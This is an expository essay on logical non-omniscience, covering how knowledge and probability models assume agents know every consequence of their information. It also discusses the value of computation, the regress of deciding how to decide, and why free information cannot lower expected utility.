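# Logical Non-Omniscience and the Choice Not to Derive What One's Information Implies

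## What an agent's information implies, and what the agent can derive

A person who knows that pi is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter has information that determines every digit of pi, but she does not know the trillionth digit. She lacks the result of a calculation, which no measurement or further fact about circles would give her. Every real agent likewise fails to know most of what follows from what it knows. Philosophers and computer scientists call this condition logical non-omniscience, and much of their work treats it as a shortfall to be modelled or excused. But sometimes an agent could do the calculation and has a reason not to. The answer may be worth less than the work, or knowing it may leave the agent worse off in dealings with someone who can predict its thoughts. Decision theorists disagree about which of these reasons are good, and it is not obvious how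 an agent can act on them without first knowing the answer.

A statement is a *logical consequence* of an agent's information if it must be true whenever the information is true. To *derive* a consequence is to work it out, by reasoning or computation, so that the agent can use it. A *logically omniscient* agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. That includes every logical truth, which follows from any information, and every mathematical truth that follows from axioms the agent accepts. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about a statement that the agent's information already settles. Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). The probability that this digit is odd seems to be one half, although the rules of arithmetic determine whether it is odd or even. *New report* (2015), from the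 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the subject with a programmer who knows a programming language and the whole text of a program but doesn't know what the program outputs.

Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) shaped the modern logic of knowledge. Early in the book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, he warned against inferring that someone knows *q* merely because he knows *p* and *q* follows from *p*. The person may not see the connection, particularly if the statements are complicated. Hintikka's first response was largely to change the vocabulary. He would not call such a person inconsistent, because in ordinary speech the word suggests irrationality or dishonesty. Instead, he proposed calling the unseen consequence "defensible" given what the person knows, and its denial "indefensible". Critics objected that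 "indefensible" blames a proposition when the fault lies in the thinker's capacities. Later, in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1989), Hintikka granted that the assumption of omniscience is obviously mistaken, but defended the framework that seemed to require it.

### How the standard models produce omniscience

The framework represents knowledge by possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. As Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, an agent knows φ if φ is true in every world she considers possible. If she is unsure whether it is raining in Paris, it is raining in some of those worlds and not in others. If she knows both φ and that φ implies ψ, then both are true in every world she considers possible. Each world obeys ordinary logic, so ψ is also true in all of them, and by the definition she knows ψ. She also knows every tautology, because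 tautologies are true in all worlds. The derivation assumes nothing about how clever she is. The trillionth digit of pi is the same in every possible world, so the model cannot represent her doubt about it.

On the possible-worlds account, a person who knows the axioms of Peano Arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) already knows all its theorems, and so could not learn them by deduction. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, connects Plato's *Meno* with the question of how anyone learns from deduction if the conclusions were already implicit in the premises. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, takes a related complaint from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, that an omniscient agent could never contemplate facts it already had, although such contemplation is most of what philosophers do.

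Omniscience gets into probability theory by a different route. Bayesians, who represent degrees of belief as probabilities between 0 and 1, usually require those degrees to be coherent. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) defines a coherent function *P* on sentences by three conditions:

- *P*(φ) = 1 for every provable φ;
- *P*(φ) = 0 for every disprovable φ;
- *P*(φ) = *P*(φ and ψ) + *P*(φ and not ψ), for all φ and ψ.

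The first condition already requires omniscience about everything provable. Together, the conditions also yield a rule about implication. If one can prove that A implies B, then "A and not B" is disprovable and has probability 0, so *P*(A) equals *P*(A and B), which cannot exceed *P*(B). Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, apply the rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (2016) traces this observation back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

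A traditional defence of the conditions is the Dutch book argument, according to which someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. This defence is too strong for mathematical statements. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, point out that a bookie can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Suppose the reasoner will buy or sell, at ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. A bookie who has computed the digit buys from her if it is a 7 and sells to her if it is not, so she loses either way. Yet ten cents is a sensible price for someone who has not done the computation. The argument shows that ignorance loses a reasoner money when she bets against someone better informed, but it does not prove that she is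 irrational.

Relaxing the conditions one at a time does not work well either. Bloom and Demski imagine a bettor who gives probability one half to each parity of the googolth digit and otherwise reasons with full classical logic. One of the two parities is false, and anything follows from a false statement about arithmetic, including that she will win a billion dollars. She therefore gives probability one half to a case in which she wins a billion, and the bet looks to be worth at least $500 million. Somebody who treats a logical impossibility as possible has to limit what she infers from it.

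### Why no real agent can be omniscient

Any piece of information has infinitely many consequences (*p* implies "*p* or *q*" for every *q*), and a finite memory cannot hold them all. The greater obstacle is the computation needed to derive them, since an agent that could derive any consequence on request would have little need to store them. Aaronson's main example is the contrast between multiplication and factoring. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the grade-school method takes about *n*² steps. Finding the prime factors of an *n*-digit number by the best method he reports for ordinary computers takes a number of steps that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of *n*, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. Much of the cryptography on the Internet has relied on this gap. The gap is a conjecture, since nobody has proved that no fast factoring method exists. Security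 researchers nonetheless reason about adversaries who cannot factor large numbers, and Halpern and Pucella note that such an adversary cannot be logically omniscient.

An example from Stalnaker, which Aaronson discusses, shows that the work needed to derive a fact depends on the question as well as on the fact. Many people can answer at once when asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591, by computing 40² − 3². They need a while to answer when asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. So there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether someone "knows" the factors. It is clearer to ask which questions she can answer, and with how much work.

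No computer program can calculate a coherent probability for every sentence of arithmetic, however much computation it is allowed. The blog post *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* states this result briefly, and a short argument proves it. Suppose some program could calculate such a *P* to any desired accuracy. Then we could write a second program, D, that contains a copy of its own text (a standard trick) and uses it as follows.

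1. D calculates the probability of the sentence "D prints 1", to within one quarter.
2. If the figure is above one half, D prints 0. Otherwise it prints 1.

D always stops, and Peano Arithmetic can prove the output of any program that stops. If the figure was above one half, D prints 0, so the sentence is disprovable and its probability should be 0, but the figure implies that it is above one quarter. If the figure was one half or less, D prints 1, so the sentence is provable and its probability should be 1, but the figure implies that it is at most three quarters. Both cases are contradictory if the axioms are consistent, so no such *P* exists. The blog post also makes the stronger claim that any computable distribution gives the fully consistent possibilities zero probability.

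Coherent distributions exist as mathematical objects. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) constructs one that a program can approach in the limit. The program's successive estimates eventually settle down, but in general nothing signals that they have. This helps little if an agent has to act on a given day. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) observe that convergence in the limit guarantees little about the finite approximations, and that the limit leaves no uncertainty about the output of any computation that terminates. They recommend working with approximations from the start.

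*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent, Alexei, who has no trouble deriving what his information implies. He plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given sequence of button presses would do in a given game. A second agent, Emmy, lives inside the world she reasons about and is smaller than it, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate model of it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known formal theory of an agent like Alexei, performs reasonably well in every computable environment, under some assumptions, but is itself uncomputable.

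### Four reasons for not having derived something

An agent may have failed to derive a consequence of its information because it cannot, because it is unaware of the question, because it has not got to it yet, or because it can but chooses not to.

Whether an agent is unable to derive something depends mostly on how much time and computing power it has. Someone who tries the primes in order will find a factor of 1591 on the twelfth attempt, but the same method could take longer than her lifetime for a number hundreds of digits long. Unawareness is different because more computing power does not remove it. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who could consider whether England would avoid war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. The statement "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent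 to "England can avoid war with France, and England either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France", but William could think only about the shorter version. A person may also simply not have considered a question. Aaronson's example is whether 83,190 is composite, which hardly anyone has ever considered but anyone can answer immediately when asked.

Declining is the fourth kind of ignorance and the one that raises a question of choice. It requires more of the agent than the other three, since she must have the question in mind, have a method for answering it, and decide not to use that method. The simplest case is L. J. Savage's bettor, for whom computing a remote digit of pi would cost more than the bet could pay. Declining is not sharply distinct from delay, since a person who keeps postponing a calculation has in effect declined it. It also doesn't require a separate decision about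 each question, because a rule such as "stop after ten minutes" leaves many consequences underived that the agent never considered individually.

The formal models of non-omniscience mostly do not capture an agent's choice not to derive what her information implies. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern 1985) introduced awareness logic, in which an agent explicitly knows a statement only if it is true in all the worlds she considers possible and she is aware of it. The same paper models a fragmented mind, a "society of minds" with separate clusters of beliefs that may contradict one another, so the agent may never combine premises from different clusters. Models with impossible worlds let the agent consider possible some worlds that contain contradictions she has not detected. Halpern and Pucella also discuss algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows whatever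 her own procedure answers with "Yes", though the procedure may return "?" instead. They recall a theorem that the awareness, impossible-worlds and algorithmic models can each represent an agent who knows exactly the statements on any finite list, provided that she need not consider any ordinary world possible. That flexibility is useful for describing what an agent knows, but it leaves unexplained why she does not know a particular statement. She may be unaware of it because she lacks the concept or because she deliberately turned her attention elsewhere, and a "?" may mean that she could not finish the computation or that she chose not to start it.

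*Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance* argues that logics weak enough to avoid omniscience often describe agents who cannot draw elementary inferences, and that nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which inferences are "obvious". Proof length, for instance, doesn't work because it depends on the proof system. The paper proposes leaving the agent all her rules of inference and limiting how often she can apply them. This is closer to what a theory of choosing not to derive needs, since an agent with a limited number of steps has to choose which inferences to draw.

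### The decision theory needed to discuss the choice

Decision theory addresses whether a step is worth taking. A *utility* is a number that represents how good an outcome is for the agent. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. If someone offers $10 for the correct trillionth digit of pi, and utility is measured in dollars, a blind guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right and so an expected utility of $1.

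A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent has before learning something. *Updating* means replacing them with probabilities that take the new information into account, and acting on the new ones. The usual rule is Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as *P*(E given H) × *P*(H) / *P*(E). Bloom and Demski point out that this rule also assumes omniscience, because an agent must already know what H implies to judge how probable H makes E. A coherent agent also has nothing to update on when she reads a proof, since she already gave the theorem probability 1.

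A *policy* is a plan for what to do in each situation the agent may face, e.g., "carry an umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it at home". An agent can evaluate a whole policy from its prior, or it can wait to see which situation has arisen, update, and choose an act. In ordinary cases the two methods lead to the same act, but they can lead to different acts when other people respond to the policy itself.

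The remaining distinction is between judging an act by what it causes and judging it by what it indicates. These give different answers in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. Suppose she is right 99% of the time. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it is full, so the expected payoff given that choice is $990,000, compared with $11,000 given the choice to take both. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever it contains.

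Demski and Garrabrant raise the same difficulty with two copies of one agent that run the same source code and have had the same experiences. The question is whether one copy should decide as though her choice determined what both do. She has no causal influence on the other copy, but it derives whatever she derives while deciding.

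## When a derivation costs more than it is worth

The simplest reason to leave a consequence underived is that the answer is not worth the work. L. J. Savage, whose axioms are a standard foundation of expected utility theory, raised this as a problem for his own theory in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To obey the theory fully, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that doing so would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

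The theory ignores the effort of computing the digit because a coherent agent is certain of it from the start, whereas a real agent has to work it out. *Two Puzzles About Computation* (Abramsky 2014) describes computing as converting implicit knowledge, which someone has if she knows a program and its input, into explicit knowledge of the output. The effort is measured by the number of steps and the workspace they need.

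The statistician I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which treats thinking as free, from *type II rationality*, which maximizes expected utility after allowing for the time and effort thinking takes. By the type II standard, Savage's bettor does nothing wrong when she guesses. Icard's *Resource Rationality* (2023) likewise holds that being rational partly means knowing when to bypass more demanding kinds of thinking. Good also proved, on standard assumptions, that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, but a digit that takes hours to compute is not free. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a common Bayesian view that every apparent exception to Good's principle involves some hidden drawback of learning, which the agent should weigh against the quality of her choice.

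### The value of a computation

To weigh the two, an agent needs a measure of what a computation is worth. Decision theorists already had one for observations. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before acting, compared with acting at once. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), made the same comparison for steps of reasoning, and Eric Horvitz had developed a closely related measure in the late 1980s. Suppose that a computation *c* will produce one of several results *r*. Write EU(*a*) for the expected utility of an act *a* by the agent's present probabilities, and EU(*a* given *r*) for its expected utility once she has seen the result. Then the *value of computation* is

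VOC(*c*) = Σ *P*(*r*) × max EU(*a* given *r*) − max EU(*a*) − cost(*c*),

where the sum runs over the possible results and each "max" picks out the best available act. The first term is what she expects to get if she computes and then chooses. The second is what she expects if she chooses now. She should compute only if the difference exceeds the cost. A result can contribute to the difference only if it would change her choice, so a computation that could not change it is worth nothing to her, however interesting the answer.

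Suppose someone offers an agent a prize worth 10 units of utility for naming the parity of a remote digit of pi, with no penalty for a wrong answer. A guess has an even chance of being right, so it is worth 5. Computing the digit first guarantees the 10, so it is worthwhile only if the effort lowers her utility by less than 5. If she already has evidence that makes her 90% sure of the parity, computing can add only 1. A rough method can also be better than an exact one. A quick method that finds the right parity 80% of the time and lowers her utility by 1 has a net value of 7, compared with 6 for an exact calculation that lowers it by 4.

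The formula uses the agent's own probabilities from before she does the computation. For a coherent agent, it would value every computation at zero minus its cost, so it is useful only to an agent who can be uncertain about mathematics. Ian Hacking's reply to Savage, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), allows for such an agent by treating a statement as possible for her until she learns that it is not.

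The cost in the formula also has to be measured in utility, which may not correspond to running time. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, points out that the expected utility of a computation need not depend on its average running time. Suppose an answer is useful only within five minutes. A method that always takes six minutes is worthless. A method that takes one minute half the time and eleven minutes otherwise has the same average running time, but gives a useful answer half the time.

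### Why one-step estimates mislead

The formula compares acting now with acting after one computation, so it can give bad advice when the agent could go on to compute something else. Suppose the prize of 10 is now for naming the parity of the sum of two remote digits, and each digit costs 1 to compute. A guess is still worth 5. Computing either digit alone leaves the agent's chance of being right at one half, because the other digit is still equally likely to be odd or even. Each computation by itself therefore has a value of −1, and an agent who considers them one at a time will guess. But if she computes both, she wins 10 and spends 2, which leaves her with 8, or 3 more than the guess was worth.

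One-step estimates, which assume that an agent will act immediately after a computation, can undervalue the computation but can't overvalue it by her own probabilities. She always has the option of acting immediately, and a plan that includes further computation may be worth more. A positive estimate therefore gives her good reason to continue, but continuing may also be worthwhile when the estimate is negative. Russell and Wefald used one-step estimates as a simplification and recognized that they can undervalue a computation whose benefit depends on later ones.

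Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe a similar failure in the standard calculation of the value of information. A secret number between 1 and 1,000 lies in a safe, and learning it is worth $1,000,000. The combination is a string of 40 binary digits, and someone offers to reveal the first 20. The standard calculation assigns the offer no value, because learning half of the combination doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the secret. Yet knowing those digits reduces the combinations she would have to try from about a trillion to about a million. At one attempt per second, the full search falls from roughly 35,000 years to 12 days. The half-combination is valuable because it makes a later computation feasible, so a calculation of its value has to include that computation.

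They also discuss what they call the value of conversation, which is the value of being able to ask questions that depend on earlier answers. Suppose an agent will receive 100 if she correctly guesses a number between 1 and 100. A helper will truthfully answer yes-or-no questions at a cost of 3 each, and seven well-chosen questions always identify the number. Without any questions, a guess is worth 1. One question halves the range and raises the value of a guess to 2, so asking it seems to lose 2 overall. Asking all seven raises the value to 100 for a total cost of 21. An agent who considered only whether the next question would pay for itself would never ask the first.

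The obvious remedy is to evaluate whole plans of computation, which is easy with two digits. But an agent with 20 candidate computations has more than a million sets to compare, even before she considers their order or lets later steps depend on earlier results. Comparing the plans could easily take more effort than the bet is worth.

### The regress of deciding how to decide

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation with its own cost. Suppose the agent in the single-digit bet thinks the calculation is equally likely to cost 2 or 10. If she has to finish whatever she starts, computing costs 6 on average and leaves her with 4, which is less than the 5 she could expect from guessing. If she could first find out the cost, she would compute at 2 (leaving 8) and guess at 10 (for 5), averaging 6.5. Finding out is therefore worth up to 1.5. But she may have to work to discover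 what finding out would cost, and then she faces the same question about that work. If every decision required a prior decision about how to make it, she would never start.

Barton Lipman addressed this regress in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). His agent may be unsure which act is best, which procedure to use for choosing an act, which procedure to use for choosing that procedure, and so on. Lipman gave conditions under which this infinite hierarchy can be represented as one well-defined decision problem, in which the agent chooses optimally given how she perceives her options. At least under those conditions, the paradox that Savage suspected does not arise. The result mainly helps theorists who want to describe a limited reasoner as an optimizer. It gives the reasoner no method for finding the optimum, and she may misperceive her options.

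In practice, people and programs stop the regress with a procedure that they don't re-examine each time. The simplest is a fixed rule. In the example with the uncertain cost, suppose the agent can now abandon the calculation and follows the rule "work until you have spent 2, then guess". Half the time she finishes and keeps 8. Otherwise she has spent 2 and makes a guess worth 5, which leaves 3. Her average is 5.5, which is better than guessing at once, and better than finding out the cost in advance if finding out costs more than 1.

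MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, adopts a fixed rule of this sort for degrees of belief about mathematics. He limits computing resources and looks for the most accurate method of assigning probabilities within that limit. He judges a method by its average score over a whole class of questions, since the best method for any single question would be to print the right answer. He uses the average rather than the worst case because, under worst-case scoring, a method that does not solve the problem exactly can do no better than answer "one half" every time.

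A sensible limit has to depend on the stakes, and someone has to work out how. If the prize in the example rises from 10 to 100, stopping after 2 gives an average of 73, whereas always finishing the calculation gives 94. MacFie sets aside the difficulty of working out the limit. He assumes that the theorist can always analyse the methods being compared. He grants that this is false, but makes the assumption because a model that included uncertainty about the analysis would face a regress.

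An agent can instead learn from experience which computations tend to be worth doing. A chess player may notice that long analysis often changes her move when many captures are available but rarely does in quiet positions. Russell and Wefald's game-playing programs used statistics from earlier searches in a similar way. Looking up such an estimate takes little computation, but its reliability depends on how closely the problem resembles the earlier ones. This kind of learning can also entrench a mistake, because someone who has learned not to think about a certain kind of problem stops collecting the evidence that could show she was wrong.

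The third practical answer is to do the hard thinking beforehand and store the result as a policy. If a policy takes 1,000 units of effort to design and saves 1 unit per decision, it has saved as much effort as it took after 1,000 decisions. The agent that runs the policy doesn't have to calculate whether to calculate. The regress moves to the designer, who has more time but still has to decide how long to keep improving the policy and foresee the situations in which the agent will use it. Bounded optimality, which asks for the best program that given hardware can run in a given environment, is a standard for the finished program and doesn't address how anyone could find it.

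Doyle weakens the regress somewhat by pointing out that rational choice, as economists define it, requires only that an agent choose an act to which she prefers no alternative. She need not calculate that the act meets this condition. A traveller who imitates a better-informed companion with similar tastes may choose very well with almost no thought. Doyle calls such choices implicitly rational, and he expects designers of artificial reasoners to prefer them to explicit calculation because they usually require less computation. So an agent can stop thinking at the right moment without having proved that it was the right moment. But she lacks assurance, because one correct choice does not show whether her rule for stopping is reliable or was right by chance.

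### Drawing only the useful conclusions

So far the agent has been deciding how to act when faced with a definite bet. Most reasoning takes place without one, and an agent then needs some standard for which conclusions to draw. Logic does not provide this standard. As Doyle remarks, its only guidance to a reasoner seems to be "If it's sound, do it!" A reasoner who followed that rule would draw many worthless conclusions, because worthless and worthwhile inferences can have the same form. From "the bridge is closed" and "if the bridge is closed, the tunnel is the only way home", a driver can infer that she must take the tunnel to get home. With an inference of the same form, she can draw a conclusion that nobody will need from the number of rivets in the bridge and a conditional about rivets.

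In an earlier paper, *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation* (1989), Doyle proposed that an agent should choose its conclusions by their expected usefulness. He distinguishes the manifest beliefs stored in an agent's memory from the constructive beliefs it produces from them when needed. In a logical theory, the constructive beliefs *C* are whatever a given set of rules can derive from the manifest beliefs *M*, so *M* determines *C*. In Doyle's theory, the agent has preferences among the sets of conclusions it could construct from *M*, and it answers questions from the set it expects to give the best results. Several sets may be equally good, so *M* no longer determines a unique *C*.

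The chosen set may contain less than logic allows. An agent with limited time may leave out conclusions that are not worth the effort of drawing, and one that detects a contradiction in its memory may select a consistent part and reason only from that. The set may also contain more than logic allows, such as the default assumption that a typical bird can fly. Doyle defends the proposal by arguing that reasoning is an activity that takes place in time, and that people ordinarily judge activities by whether they are rational choices. He draws on the philosopher Gilbert Harman's observation that inference is not the same as implication. Harman also warned against cluttering the mind with trivial consequences. By Doyle's standard, these departures from logic are correct performance, although they would be failures under a logical theory.

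An agent that constructed every candidate set to find the best one would do more work than an agent that drew every conclusion it could. Doyle therefore asks only that the agent behave as if it had chosen the best set. This is implicit rationality again, and the designer still has to find a mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A more serious worry is that a useful conclusion can be false. A patient may sleep better if she believes that her operation will succeed, even if the evidence is poor, and a theory that selects beliefs for their good effects seems to recommend that belief. Doyle limits the candidates to conclusions that the manifest beliefs indicate, but he also permits the agent to omit some of those beliefs, which might be the discouraging ones. One can avoid the problem by accepting only the half of the proposal that lets usefulness determine which questions an agent takes up,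 and leaving the answers to evidence. An agent would then be justified in leaving a digit of pi uncomputed, but not in believing that the digit is even because it would like that to be true.

### Choosing an algorithm and paying to run it

Halpern and Pass, with Seeman, give the most explicit model of an agent for whom thinking carries a penalty. The agent chooses a Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer program), which determines the act. Each machine has a *complexity* on each input, which may be its running time, the memory it uses, the size of the program or even the difficulty of thinking of it. The agent's utility depends on both the act and the complexity.

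In their main example, an agent is shown a number and asked whether it is prime. She wins $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and receives $1 if she says "pass." She can't use a computer. She can easily find the answer for a small number, but for a large one it may be best to run a quick, usually reliable test and pass if it hasn't finished in a reasonable time.

There is an obstacle to modelling even this simple case. If the agent chooses her algorithm after seeing *n*, the best choice is always trivial. If *n* is prime, it is the program that prints "prime" and halts, and otherwise it is the program that prints "not prime" and halts. Of course she does not know which of the two she wants. Halpern and colleagues therefore add a *state of nature* that settles whether *n* is prime, what each algorithm will output and how complex its run will be. The agent has probabilities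 for these states. Some of the states are mathematically impossible, e.g., one in which *n* is prime although it really has factors, but she cannot tell which. The expected utility of an algorithm *M* is then

EU(*M*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*, output of *M*, complexity of *M*),

where *s* is the state, *t* is the input and the sum runs over all pairs of the two.

In the formal version of the example, the inputs are below 2⁴⁰, a correct answer is worth 10 and a pass is worth 1. The complexity penalty is 10 for an algorithm that takes more than 2²⁰ steps (about a million) and 0 otherwise. A method that is always right but always late is therefore worth 0, so the agent should pass instead. Suppose she believes that another method is always right and has a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. Running it to the end is worth two-thirds of 10 on average, or about 6.7. She can do better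 by modifying it to pass just before the deadline if it has no answer yet. She then gets 10 with probability two-thirds and 1 otherwise, for an average of 7.

The original story with dollars needs an extra assumption. Fewer than 4% of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime. If someone draws the number at random, an agent who knows this can say "not prime" without calculating and expect to win more than $900. Passing makes sense only if she has no such information, or if whoever chose the number made primes about as likely as composites. A guess at even odds is worth $0, less than the $1 for passing. The value of a computation depends on how well the agent could do without it, and easily acquired background knowledge may already let her do quite well.

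In the model, running an algorithm lowers the agent's utility, and the model can treat discovering one the same way. But finding which available algorithm has the highest expected utility does not lower her utility. The regress ends at the choice of algorithm because the theorist ends it there. This is reasonable in a theory that describes what the best choice would be, but it means that the model, like Lipman's result, is not a procedure the agent could follow.

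### Ignoring evidence because it costs something to read

Halpern and colleagues use the model to explain why people often give too much weight to early evidence. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent receives a series of independent signals, each of which matches the bit with some probability above one half. Each signal she absorbs slightly reduces her payoff, and guessing the bit correctly adds 1 to it. After a certain number of signals, absorbing another would lower her expected payoff, so she ignores the rest and looks to an observer as if she is biased towards her first impressions.

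The following figures are for signals that are right 70% of the time and cost 0.03 each. The agent fixes the number of signals in advance and guesses the answer that most of them favor, breaking ties at random.

| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Total cost | Net expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.03 | 0.670 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.06 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.09 | 0.694 |
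| 4 | 0.784 | 0.12 | 0.664 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.15 | 0.687 |

She does best with three signals. The second signal alone adds nothing, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. An agent who looked only one step ahead would therefore stop too early here as well.

The same mechanism can lead two people to opposite conclusions even when each updates correctly on all the evidence she takes in. Suppose they begin with slightly different opinions about whether a defendant is guilty and are presented with the same evidence, which favours innocence at first and guilt more strongly later. The early evidence may make the first person confident enough of innocence that she stops listening. The second, who began less inclined towards innocence, keeps listening and becomes convinced of guilt.

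These explanations show that a penalty for thinking could produce the biases, but not that it does. The theorist is free to choose the penalty, and many stopping points are optimal under some choice of it. Someone who ignores good evidence out of stubbornness would also behave the same way. A limit on memory can produce some of the same behaviour too. Halpern and colleagues report that the economist Andrea Wilson obtained polarization from agents who face no penalty for computation but have only a fixed number of memory states. In their own work on a changing environment, simple agents of this type come close to the best possible payoff as the number of states grows, if the environment changes rarely. These agents also reproduce behaviour that Erev, Ert and Roth observed in experiments.

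### How well people and language models match effort to value

A better test is to observe the steps of thinking directly. Callaway, van Opheusden, Gul and colleagues did this in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources in Human Planning* (2022). Participants planned routes in a game that hid rewards until they clicked on them. The clicks recorded which possible futures participants examined, in what order, and when they stopped. The researchers also derived the best planning strategy when each step of planning carries a penalty. Familiar shortcuts, such as always examining the most promising route next, came close to this optimum in some environments and fell well short in others. Participants adapted to these differences, and their planning broadly matched the optimal strategy, though with systematic deviations. No single shortcut accounted for their planning. This is considerably stronger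 evidence than a bias that fits some unmeasured penalty on thinking, but the game divided planning into visible, discrete steps, unlike ordinary deliberation.

Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer provide another test, because one can count the tokens (words or fragments of words) they produce. Chen, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, found that such models could use about twenty times as many tokens as conventional models to reach the same answer to a trivial sum. The models often found the correct answer on their first attempt and then solved the problem again in other ways, which could add little. The researchers then trained one of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, to prefer shortened versions of its own correct responses. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the trained model used about half as many tokens with no loss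 of accuracy.

That training removed much worthless computation, but it did not test whether the model could respond to the stakes, since every problem in the set counted equally. A system that has learned to think less about easy questions has an estimate of how much further thought would improve its answer. To decide whether to compute a remote digit of pi, it would also need to consider the prize. An experiment could test whether it does this by varying the prize while holding the difficulty fixed.

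## Why free information should not hurt, and when it does

Suppose that thinking is free. A device computes remote digits of pi instantly, and an agent can read its answer before she decides how to act. I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that she cannot expect to lose by reading it. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. As Neth notes in *Rational Aversion to Information*, Frank Ramsey and L. J. Savage gave similar arguments.

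### Good's theorem

Someone offers the agent a bet that gains her 6 if a certain digit is even and loses her 10 if it is odd. She gives each parity probability one half. If she has to decide without reading the digit, the bet's expected value is ½ × 6 − ½ × 10 = −2, so she declines it and gets 0. If she reads the digit first, she can accept the bet when the digit is even and decline it when it is odd, so her expected gain is ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3.

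Good's theorem generalizes this comparison. In the notation used for the value of computation, it states that

Σ *P*(*r*) × max EU(*a* given *r*) ≥ max EU(*a*).

The left side is the value of learning before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The proof has three steps.

1. Let *b* be the best act by her present probabilities. Its expected utility is the weighted average of its expected utilities given each result, so EU(*b*) = Σ *P*(*r*) × EU(*b* given *r*).
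2. After learning *r*, she chooses the best act given *r*. She can still choose *b*, so the best act is at least as good as *b*. That is, max EU(*a* given *r*) ≥ EU(*b* given *r*).
3. Multiply both sides by *P*(*r*) and add over all the results. The left side becomes the left side of the theorem. The right side becomes EU(*b*), which is the best she can expect if she chooses now.

In the example, *b* is the act of declining the bet, and its value is 0 whatever the digit is. Learning helps because another act is better when the digit is even. The two sides of the theorem are equal only when one act is best whatever she learns.

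The theorem is about averages, so an agent can still be unlucky. In Neth's example, two horses seem equally likely to win a race. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so without more information the best choice is not to bet. One horse runs better in rain and the other in sunshine, so an accurate weather forecast would raise one horse's chance of winning to three quarters. A bet on that horse is then worth ¾ × $1 − ¼ × $2 = $0.25. An agent who bets on the forecast will lose $2 a quarter of the time, when without it she would have lost nothing, but she does better on average.

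The argument depends on the second step of the proof, which is that an informed agent can always do what she would have done in ignorance. Information should therefore at worst be useless to her. When free information does harm an agent acting alone, it is because she expects not to act as she would have in ignorance, even though she would do better if she did.

### Whether the proof covers deduction

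A digit of pi, unlike a weather forecast, can turn out only one way. A coherent agent already knows the digit, so she learns nothing from the device. For her the theorem is true but trivial, since both sides equal 6 if the digit is even and 0 if it is odd. The agent who values her situation at 3 is averaging over two cases, one of which is impossible.

The algebra still holds for her. It requires that her probabilities for the results add up to 1, and that her expected utility for each act be the average of its expected utilities given each result, weighted by those probabilities. It doesn't require every result to be logically possible. The theorem therefore extends to deduction if one can give a sensible account of the cases she averages over.

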